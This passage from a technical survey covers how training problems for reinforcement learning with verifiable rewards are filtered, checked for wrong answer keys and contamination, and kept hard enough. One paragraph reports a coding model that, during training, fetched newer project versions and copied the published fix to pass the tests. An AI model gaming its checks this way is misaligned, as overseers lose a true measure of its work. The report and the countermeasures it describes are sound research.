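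Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process at the chipmaker Nvidia in *AceReason-Nemotron*. They combined NuminaMath with DeepScaleR, filtered the problems by format and gave DeepSeek-R1 up to eight attempts at each one. They kept a problem only if the model's most common answer was correct, a stricter test than requiring one correct attempt. They also removed problems that the model could answer briefly, leaving about 49,000. If they began with all of NuminaMath's roughly 860,000 problems, they kept about 5%.

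Chen and colleagues looked at some of the problems that R1 never solved. They often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors, which suggests that repeated failure by a strong enough model is a fairly good sign of a defect. They don't say how many of these problems were sound, so their result doesn't show how many sound, hard problems they lost.

For programming, the same team kept 8,520 problems. They excluded tasks that R1 failed eight times, as well as tasks with several valid outputs, where a simple comparison would mark some correct answers wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, cleaned three public programming collections and were left with 6,753 problems. When a problem appeared more than once, they preferred the copies from the two collections with extensive tests.

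### How many answer keys are wrong

Few researchers have measured errors in the answer keys of public training sets. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a set that other researchers had built to test the effect of wrong answers. It paired each problem, taken from DeepScaleR, with a small model's answer that the verifier had marked wrong. Eight of the 20 answers they sampled were actually correct.

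Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set and found that the answer key was missing a valid answer for 9.0% of the problems. For example, the sum of the prime factors of 2024 is 36 if repeated factors count once and 40 if they count every time, so a key that lists only 36 excludes a reasonable answer. They also found correct answers that the verifier had rejected because of their format. They then removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems.

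The 9.0% covers only problems on which a model had apparently failed, and incomplete keys are more common among those than in DeepScaleR as a whole. Judging from the numbers, the set started with about 15,300 problems, so roughly 1,400 had incomplete keys, or about 3.4% of DeepScaleR's 40,000 or so problems. The true rate could be higher, since the check did not cover problems that the model got right. It could also be lower, because Zhu and Kang relied on OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to find the missing answers and it may have accepted some wrong ones.

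Errors are far more common in BIRD, a public set for training models to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62%. Writing a correct query requires knowing what the question means and how the database stores its information, so there is more room for error than in a contest problem with a numerical answer. This rate is weak evidence about mathematics sets, but it shows that a popular dataset can have mostly faulty answers.

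### What wrong answers do to training

The damage from a wrong answer key depends on whether the model can produce the same wrong answer, a distinction made in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). In the earlier AIME example, a key of 187 would only waste computing time, because none of the rollouts reached that number. If the key were 94, which two of the rollouts reached by mistake, the update would reward that mistake.

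Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that verifier errors mainly slow training down as long as the verifier is better than chance. It measures this with J = TPR − FPR, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (unrelated to the J in MinHash). A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, so the model still learns. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but adds that they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

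Unlike random grading errors, errors from a wrong answer key repeat on every attempt, so extra attempts do not average them out. Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model entirely on wrong answers, and its accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than after training on correct ones. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% wrong answers, accuracy was 1.5% lower. If about 3% of the answers in a set like DeepScaleR are wrong, they probably reduce accuracy only slightly. On the database task, however, training on the original BIRD answers gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

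### Finding and fixing the errors

A stronger or different model can catch errors that another missed, and agreement between several solvers is better evidence than one match. It isn't proof, because models can make the same common mistake or remember the same wrong answer from the web. Huang and colleagues compare the answers that different datasets give to the same question. This exposes conflicts without anyone solving the problem, but it misses errors that every dataset copied from the same source.

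Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, used software to compare them with the answer under review, and had a second model judge whether differently written answers were equivalent. They then checked samples of 100 by hand and revised the judge's instructions when they found mistakes. The last sample contained none, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. For BIRD they used people throughout. One author corrected each example, another checked the correction, and a third settled disagreements.

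Human review is practical if models first narrow down what needs checking. If two people each spent ten minutes on every problem, reviewing all 204,112 problems that Albalak and colleagues kept would take about 68,000 hours. Reviewing only the 34,900 unverified ones would take fewer than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. It would also focus reviewers on the hardest problems, which an automatic filter would otherwise discard. Olympiad problems may well take longer than ten minutes, and the reviewers would need to be good enough to solve them.

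### How many hard problems remain

These yields help narrow the earlier estimate of 147,000 to 395,000 hard problems. Much of that estimate comes from sources that researchers had already filtered for checkable answers, such as *DeepMath-103K*. The main exception is competition mathematics, which contributed 35,000 problems to the low estimate and 283,000 to the high one. Counting rewritten questions, 28% of the problems from olympiad sites remained after cleaning. Applying that rate to the competition problems leaves about 10,000 in the low estimate and 80,000 in the high one. Adding the roughly 112,000 hard problems from other sources, without reducing them, gives a new range of about 122,000 to 192,000.

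The 28% is probably too low for this purpose. It reflects the removal of near-copies, which the competition count had already excluded, and of some correct problems that failed the solving test because they were too hard. On the other hand, some of the textbook questions may need an explanation that no simple program can mark.

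## Finding problems the model has already seen

A unique, checkable problem with a correct answer is still of little use if the model has already memorized that answer. Removing training problems that also appear in tests probably eliminates only a few percent of the hard ones. The loss from problems the model memorized from the web could be much larger, but its size is uncertain because the evidence comes mostly from tests.

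### Three kinds of damage

"Contamination" can mean three things. The best known is a test question that ends up in the training set. This makes the test score unreliable, since the model may get the question right without being able to solve others like it. The training may still be fine, and the developer can fix the problem by deleting the question or choosing another test.

A model can also memorize a training problem during pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and this makes later training on the problem less effective. Suppose that in eight rollouts, a model reaches the right answer by reasoning in two, recalls it and writes a plausible argument around it in three, and fails in three. The average reward is 5/8, so under the simplest version of GRPO each of the five correct rollouts gets an advantage of +0.375, and three-fifths of the total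 positive advantage goes to recall. If the three recalled rollouts had failed, the two sound ones would have received +0.75 each. If the model recalls the answer every time, the problem gives no training signal.

A private problem loses value when someone publishes it. A company can use a secret problem as a trustworthy test, or as training material that its competitors lack, so a buyer might want an exclusive contract. Once the problem is on the web, it may end up in the next generation of models' pretraining data, along with its solution.

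### Comparing the texts

The easiest way to find test questions in a training set is to look for shared wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a strict 9-gram filter discards a training problem if it shares any run of nine words with a test question. For example, the invented test question "Find the number of positive integers less than 500 that are divisible by 7 but not by 3" has 18 words and therefore ten 9-grams, all of which an exact copy would share.

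Changing 500 to 900 alters nine of the ten word sequences. The tenth, "that are divisible by 7 but not by 3", still matches, so the filter discards the new problem even though its answer is 86 instead of 48. Like MinHash, the filter misses rewordings, such as "How many whole numbers under 500 are multiples of 7 but not of 3?", and it would also miss a translation.

*DeepMath-103K* used a method that can catch reworded questions. For each of the 2,869,000 questions in its starting pool, it compared embeddings to find the five most similar questions in 14 well-known tests. Llama-3.3-70B then judged whether any of the five was the same question or a paraphrase, which took up to 14 million comparisons. This method can still miss a copy if five other test questions rank as more similar, or if the judge makes a mistake.

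The pool came only from the training portions of its sources and excluded known test material, but it still contained matches for 90% of the questions in AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and for 76.6% of those in MATH-500, a widely used sample of 500 questions from MATH. The rates were 35.7% for Minerva Math and 33.6% for OlympiadBench.

Some of those matches are only related problems, not copies. In one published example, the forum question asks for the largest amount that coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise cannot make exactly, which is 7. The AMC question uses coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents and asks for the sum of the digits of the largest such amount. That amount is 29, so the answer is 11. Training on the forum question would give a model useful practice, but not the answer to the AMC question. The true rates of copying are therefore probably lower than the reported ones.

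He and colleagues also checked several finished training sets, including DeepScaleR and Open-R1, against MATH-500. They used a stricter definition of a match, counting two problems only if they were more than 90% similar, based on how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. Most of the sets still contained some MATH-500 questions, but *DeepMath-103K* did not.

### Asking the model to finish the question

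Comparing texts requires access to both, and most AI companies do not publish their pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the models' memory directly. They gave each model the first part of a question, let it continue with the words it gave the highest probability, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. The table shows the results when the models received the first 60% of each question. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

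| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly from the same incomplete prompts, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill does not easily explain this, since a model normally needs the full question to solve a problem. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen's score fell to 2%.

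The result depends on how much of the question the model is given. With 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 and Llama completed three, probably because the last few words of a contest problem are often easy to guess. An exact-match test can also miss memorized problems, since one changed word counts as a failure and the model may have been trained on a different version of the problem.

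### Training gains that came from memory

The Qwen results matter for research on RLVR because many studies used these models. Some had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment, giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while a Llama model's accuracy barely improved or fell.

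They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing at each of two difficulty levels. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined it.

Their explanation depends on clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random increases and decreases largely cancel out. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, but the lower one still does. Random rewards therefore tend to raise the probability of words the model was already confident about, and for a memorized problem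 those words lead to the right answer.

Part of the apparent gain also came from formatting. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower with the standard chat format than without it, and training with random rewards mostly restored the higher score.

A reported RLVR gain for a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, AMC or AIME 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the method taught the model to reason better. Correct rewards still worked on the new problems, so the study doesn't show that RLVR as a whole is ineffective. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the new arithmetic problems also differed from contest problems in having long decimal answers and partial credit for close answers.

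Problems that a model saw during reinforcement learning are harder to detect than those it saw in pretraining. Most detectors look for text that the model predicts unusually well, but RLVR rewards right answers and does not train the model to reproduce particular wording. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, mixed half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 questions into a training set of about 46,000 problems. Existing detectors did little better than chance at identifying which half the model had seen.

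Their alternative asks the model to solve a problem and then solve it again in a different way. If the model's uncertainty from word to word follows nearly the same pattern both times, the method flags the problem as one the model probably trained on. It beat the older detectors by up to 30% on a standard measure of accuracy. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at activity inside the model, and also reports better results than methods that use only the model's output. These tools are mainly useful to outsiders, because a developer can look up which problems it used for reinforcement learning.

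### Testing on new problems

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on old and new problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on contests within hours or days of the problems' release, and used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview, another Qwen model, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest that is less likely to be in training sets.

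This comparison gives an average for a whole paper and can't show which problems a model has seen. It is also imprecise. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, a model that scores 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a 10-point gap for a single model could be chance. The same pattern across many models is better evidence.

A new contest can also contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for earlier versions of the 2025 questions and found similar ones for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Six of the eight AIME matches were on Math Stack Exchange, the main source of *DeepMath-103K*. Most were easier problems and had little effect on the overall results. The Qwen models had completed none of the AIME 2025 questions when given the first 60% of each, even though some had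 similar versions online, so a score of zero on that test does not guarantee that a model has never seen the problem in some form.

MathArena has since retired its contest tests because models became too good at them and because of concerns about contamination. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements drawn from recent research papers. One, ArXivMath, has questions with final answers and normally gets a new edition every month. A language model selects papers, writes a question from each and checks it, and then a person reviews the questions. An edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human work, and it leaves the active set after three months. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, 25 of them from papers that had settled an open problem.

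In results up to October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest estimated score across the three tests, at 80.6%, and answered 90.4% of October's ArXivMath questions correctly. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led on the hardest test, which requires formal proofs in Lean, with 47.2%. Models nearly always scored about the same on test editions from before and after their release, so contamination seems to have had little effect so far.

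Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a private test written by experts. Replacing problems frequently may therefore work about as well as keeping them secret, at least for ranking models. Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check results on private tests, and that the owners may give only some companies access.

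Replacement is less practical for training, which needs far more problems. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their process on older papers and obtained almost 6,000 questions with solutions. A small model trained on a larger model's answers to these questions gained 2.8 percentage points on ArXivMath. But a model may have read the older papers during pretraining, so memorization is again a risk.

### Published fixes in programming tasks

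Tasks taken from public software projects have the additional weakness that their solutions are usually public. A typical task gives the model an old version of a project and asks it to fix a bug that the developers fixed long ago. The model may remember their fix from pretraining or find it while working on the task.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that during training, the model sometimes looked for a newer version of the software project it was asked to fix and copied the solution. It passed the tests and earned the reward without working out the repair. A fix can also leak through files left over from preparing the task, such as build records and stored copies of the finished program.

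Xiaomi removed these files, deleted the project's later history and restricted network access. It then had a separate AI agent search the prepared tasks for remaining leaks. The agent found many that the team had not seen during training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and search until the agent found no more. Xiaomi continued to review the model's work during training and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that the model had cheated. A developer therefore has to keep paying for cleaning after collecting the tasks.

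Cleaning cannot remove a fix from the model's memory. This problem contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that companies had used since 2024 to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the set. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each reproduced a published fix or details of the task description for at least some of them.

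Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Many of the flawed tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. A model that has memorised the original fix has an advantage on these tasks because it can reproduce those details. Training on such tasks would therefore reward memorisation more than the skill of solving the problem.

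OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, also switched to it on its public dashboard, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation after an audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' scores on the set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

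### How many training problems this removes

The high overlap rates in *DeepMath-103K*'s starting pool are percentages of each test's questions, and the tests are small. About 507 questions from AIME 2024, MATH-500 and Minerva Math have matches in the pool. Even if each had ten copies there, deleting every copy would remove only about 5,000 of the pool's 2,869,000 questions, or 0.2%.

The share removed is larger for hard problems, because olympiad tests draw on the same contests as the training sets. Omni-MATH, for example, has 4,428 problems. If all of them were in the earlier estimate of 122,000 to 192,000 hard problems, reserving Omni-MATH as a test would reduce that supply by between 2% and 4%.

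Memorization could reduce the supply much more. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized hard training problems at the rate it completed AIME 2024 questions, removing the affected 20% would leave 98,000 to 154,000. At the MATH-500 rate of 54.6%, only 55,000 to 87,000 would remain. These figures are illustrations, since Wu and colleagues tested for memorization of test questions, not training problems. The rates may be too high for ordinary training problems, which appear on fewer websites than famous test questions, and too low for the strongest models, which are much larger and were probably trained on more of the web.

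A developer could check which problems a model has already seen by having it complete each of 192,000 truncated problems once. This would take less than 1% of the 31 million attempts that Albalak and colleagues used to check answers. The developer would still need to use the results carefully, because a model that can reproduce a question may not be able to answer it. If the model solves such a problem every time, the problem would be removed anyway as too easy.

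## Measuring how many problems are still hard enough

In October 2026, about one in eight problems in a large public collection was still useful for training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At that rate, the 122,000 to 192,000 hard problems left after cleaning would include roughly 15,000 to 23,000 that this model could learn from. A problem no longer helps train a model with RLVR once that model solves it every time, but a weaker model may still learn from it.

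### Counting learnable problems

A developer counts the problems still useful for training a model by having the model attempt each one several times, under the length limit planned for that training, and keeping those it solves in some attempts but not all.

Lu and colleagues did this for about 78,000 mathematics problems from four public sets: DAPO-Math-17K, Skywork-OR1, Turing Open-RL and part of StackMathQA. They ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem, with a limit of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

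| Result of eight rollouts | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 81.5% | 63,600 |
| Solved in some rollouts | 12.2% | 9,500 |
| Never solved | 6.3% | 4,900 |

For every problem that was too hard, about 13 were too easy, even though other researchers had assembled these sets largely for this kind of training.

Removing the other 88% improved the training. In a small test, Lu and colleagues took a sample of 6,922 problems with the same mix of difficulty as the full collection. They trained one copy of the model on the whole sample and another on only its 862 learnable problems. After about one pass through the data, the copy trained on 862 problems had the higher average accuracy. In a larger experiment, training on the full collection raised the model's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 62.3%, while training on only the learnable problems that the model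 could also finish within the limit raised the average to 67.0%.

That gain depended on the length limit, which was 16K tokens in both training and testing. With 32K tokens, the untrained model scored 75.9% and the one trained on the filtered problems scored 72.0%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish sooner. On 47 especially hard contest problems, however, the filtered training raised accuracy from 16.2% to 18.9% even at 32K.

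### How the count moves

To see how much the choice of model matters, Lu and colleagues took the 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did not always solve. When they switched to gpt-oss-120b, 32.3% of these problems, or about 5,000, moved between the three groups. Some of this movement is probably chance, since the same model can solve a problem in all eight attempts in one test and in only seven in the next.

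The share of problems that are hard enough is larger still for a much smaller model. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K, one of the four sets in the large collection. With a limit of 16K tokens, all 32 of the model's attempts failed on more than half of the problems.

The length limit has a similar effect. On the 15,470 harder problems, raising the limit from 16K to 64K tokens cut the share that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so about 3,500 problems that had looked impossible could be solved with more tokens. Qu and colleagues found that such problems often cause little trouble in training, because models learn to shorten their reasoning. A developer who discards every problem that a model never solves at a short limit would therefore lose some useful ones.

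The number of useful problems also changes during training. *Composition-RL* (2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 12,000 MATH problems. The share it always solved rose from almost zero to over half within 50 training steps, then levelled off at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful problems. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) argue that any fixed collection will become less useful in this way. Their argument is strongest for problems that become too easy. An improving model may also start to solve some problems it used to fail, although experiments with hints show that this happens less often than one might hope.

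### How many attempts are enough

Eight rollouts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. When the true pass rate p is low, the chance of failing all N attempts, (1 − p)^N, falls slowly as N grows.

| True pass rate | No success in 8 | No success in 64 | No success in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 66% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

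At the usual 95% confidence level, 0 passes in 8 attempts is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 31%. For 0 passes in 128 attempts, the upper limit is 2.3%.

Lu and colleagues provide an empirical check on this. They took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times at the 16K limit and had the same model try each one eight more times. It solved 118 of them, or 9.5%, at least once, and 1.7% of all the new attempts were correct. Both figures are consistent with about a sixth of the problems having a true pass rate near 10% and the rest having a pass rate of zero. If the same were true of the 4,900 never-solved problems in the full collection, about 800 would be learnable, a small addition to the 9,500 already counted.

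Errors at the easy end affect far more problems. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a small model 128 times on each of 7,500 MATH problems. The model got more than 120 attempts right on 4,602 problems, but failed at least once on 2,147 of those (47%). With only eight attempts per problem, it would have made no mistakes on most of these 2,147. The more attempts a developer runs per problem, the more problems meet the strict definition of learnable.

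Those extra problems are worth less, however. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, the weight of a problem in training is proportional to

w = √(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score is 0.5 for a problem with a 50% pass rate, 0.14 at 2% or 98%, and zero at 0% or 100%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. These problems produced almost no advantage signal, and the updates came mainly from the term that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

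People who build training tasks seem to use narrower limits on pass rates than "strictly between 0 and 1". Several of those Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These rules differ slightly, because a model can easily fail 64 times in a row on a problem with a true pass rate of 2%.

One reason for the minimum is that a task nobody has solved may be impossible, for example because its verifier is faulty. A developer can rule this out by having another person solve the task without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may learn to solve the hardest ones later, and dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The likely reason for this upper limit is that the model has less left to gain from such a task than from a harder one. The formula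 alone doesn't explain the limit, because the weight at 70% is still 92% of its maximum.

Testing all 78,000 problems 128 times would take about 10 million rollouts. Developers can avoid most of these by sampling in stages. Kim and colleagues estimate that they could have cut their test from 3.32 billion tokens to 0.64 billion by attempting every problem 16 times, then continuing only with the problems the model had solved every time and stopping on each at the first failure.

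### Problems the model nearly always solves

The most common reason a problem stops being useful for training is that it has become too easy. Kim and colleagues found a way to keep learning from these problems by starting the model partway through one of its rare failed attempts.

Suppose a model nearly always solves the AIME problem about sequences, but one attempt restricts the fixed step to 10, omits the smaller steps and ends with the answer 94. The training software cuts this attempt off soon after the mistake and has the model continue from that point several times. Some continuations correct the error and reach 178, while others still end with 94, so the group again contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 16 rollouts produce fewer than one failure on average. If the continuations succeed half the time, 16 of them produce about eight failures.

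For each of the 2,147 nearly always solved problems, Kim and colleagues took one wrong attempt by a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They ran 32 continuations from each point and kept the point where the success rate was closest to 50%. They then trained the same model and compared its average score on five mathematics tests with the score from ordinary training.

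| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 problems, started normally | 40.7% |
| The 2,147 problems, started from failed attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The old problems were about as useful as the same number of new ones. Their slight lead probably means little, since it shrank to 0.1 points when the new problems had a longer limit. Carefully choosing where to cut each failed attempt also made little difference, since cutting every one in half, with no testing, gave 44.3%. When progress stopped, a second round with fresh mistakes raised the score only from 44.5% to 45.0%.

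The training made the model better at recovering from errors, but the model gained less from a good start. When it was given the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 before the training. When it was given the first 30% of a correct one, its accuracy rose by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 before. Adding the rest of the learnable MATH problems to the training set reduced the average score to 42.3%, for reasons that are not yet clear. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model on mathematics, so the method may work less well for the strongest models, where it is most needed.

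It also can't help with problems the model never gets wrong, such as the 2,455 that the small model solved in all 128 attempts. The potential supply is still large. If more attempts produced a usable mistake on just a tenth of the 63,600 problems that gpt-oss-120b always solved, that would be about 6,400 problems, more than the number it never solved.

### Problems the model never solves

Most problems that are too hard for a model stay unsolved after ordinary training. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found that Qwen3-1.7B could not solve 147 of 2,000 competition problems in 64 attempts each. After 1,200 steps of training on all 2,000, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three-quarters of the 147.

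Hints can make such problems learnable. Zhu and Han had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a step-by-step solution, then showed the small model the first part.

| Share of the solution shown | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three-quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Since the model won't have hints when people use it, training has to withdraw them. Zhu and Han set a maximum hint length for each problem, which started at the length of the full solution. Each time the problem came up, the software chose a random hint length between zero and the maximum. If at least half of the attempts succeeded, that length became the new maximum. The maximum never rose, even when attempts failed. By the end of training, about 60% of the prompts had no hint.

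Training on 128 of the unsolved problems in this way raised the model's average on nine tests from 36.8% to 47.3%. Ordinary training on all 2,000 problems reached 44.3%. The two runs had the same number of training steps, so the method used fewer problems but not necessarily less computing. Training the model to reproduce the stronger model's solutions gave only 39.8%, so copying alone does not explain the gain. Ordinary training was slightly better on new problems from the same source, at 68.6% compared with 68.2%.

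Qu and colleagues used the beginnings of solutions written by people or other trusted sources as hints, and trained on a mix of prompts with and without them. The trained model solved 10% more of the hard problems, and its accuracy on recent contest problems rose from 48% to as much as 58%. They also found that adding easy problems slowed progress on the hard ones, because the updates mostly improved answers the model could already reach. Developers who want a model to learn from the hardest problems may therefore need to train it on them separately.

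A model can also become good at finishing a partial solution without becoming able to start one. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, address this by changing how much credit each hinted attempt receives. If p is the pass rate without a hint and q is the pass rate with one, their method multiplies the advantages, on average, by

- p/q for right answers
- (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong answers

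If a hint raises the pass rate from 2% to 50%, right answers get only 4% of their usual credit, while the penalty for wrong answers nearly doubles. Right answers that the model might have reached without the hint keep more credit than those that depend heavily on it. The drawback is that as the pass rate without the hint approaches zero, so does the credit for right answers, and the model learns almost entirely from its failures.

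They tested several methods on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times. Ordinary training averaged 27.8% on three tests, their version of the method from Qu and colleagues averaged 30.3%, and their own averaged 31.7%. With smaller models, some methods that lacked the correction did worse than ordinary training, though each result comes from a single run. Even the successful methods left most of the 595 problems unsolved. After training with the corrected method, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 14.8% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

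Other methods help the model without putting a hint in its prompt. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used after every attempt in a group has failed. A second model that has seen an expert solution narrows the options for each next word, and the model in training chooses among them. This produced a correct attempt for up to 80% of the failed groups and raised average scores by about 4 points over ordinary training.

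Sometimes the model can find a solution if it tries another approach. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that training it to switch strategies recovered 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO. If the model has solved a hard problem once, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts new attempts partway through that successful attempt. It reached the same training reward twice as fast as the best alternative tested, including the compute used to find the successful attempts.

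Seeing the solution to an easier problem can be enough for a model to solve a harder one. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had always failed, even though its attempts had finished within the limit. For each one, they wrote a simpler problem that used some of the same reasoning and showed the model its worked solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. They did not train the model in this experiment, so the result shows that it could solve most of these problems with help, but not that the improvement would last without it.

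Most of these methods need correct solutions, which *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes are expensive to obtain in large numbers. A stronger model can supply them for training a small model, but a company training the strongest model may have no better model to use. Lu and colleagues used five leading models to solve their 98 problems, and the best solved only 59 on its first attempt. For the hardest problems, the company may have to pay a person to write the full solution as well as the answer.

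## How many problems a training run uses and how often they can be reused

Developers have disclosed using from about 3,500 to 200,000 problems for reinforcement learning. They can train on the same problem many times, but nobody has established a reliable limit. If each problem can safely be used 25 times, the 15,000 to 23,000 hard public problems that suit gpt-oss-120b would last roughly 240 to 370 steps of one of the largest runs disclosed in 2026.

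### What developers have disclosed

A run works through its problems in batches, one per training step, so its average reuse factor is

reuse factor = problems per step × steps ÷ distinct problems

Few developers publish all three numbers needed to calculate how often a training run reuses its problems: the number of problems, the batch size and the number of steps. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the roughly 17,000 problems of DAPO-Math-17K, in batches of 128 problems, and kept the version from step 460. By then the run had used each problem about 3.5 times on average.

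The two best-known counts of problems used in a training run date from 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 88,000 checkable problems, while Alibaba used only 3,995 in the reasoning stage of Qwen3 (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Over 170 training steps, the largest Qwen3 model's score on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, or four to five more of the 30 questions. Many models have seen those questions before, but the finished model scored nearly as well on AIME 2025 (81.5%), so memory probably explains little of the result. Alibaba did not give the number of problems per step, but the run would have used each problem about five times at 128 per step and about 22 times at 512.

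Reports from 2026 tend to give more detail about computing than about problems. An exception is the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the Korean company Upstage. The model's first phase of reinforcement learning used about 200,000 prompts, many of them machine-written. According to the report, about half of the science and mathematics prompts are in Korean, and all of those are synthetic because so little Korean material exists.

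Nvidia does not give the total number of problems used to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Each step of the main stage used 8,192 rollouts (attempts), 16 per problem, so it covered 512 problems. Nvidia also trained more than ten specialist models and used them to teach the final one. For the contest programming specialist, it discarded every problem that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, which left 3,500. Training on these raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 2.4 points from about 90%. Nvidia says it is releasing its training data, so outsiders may be able to count the other problems.

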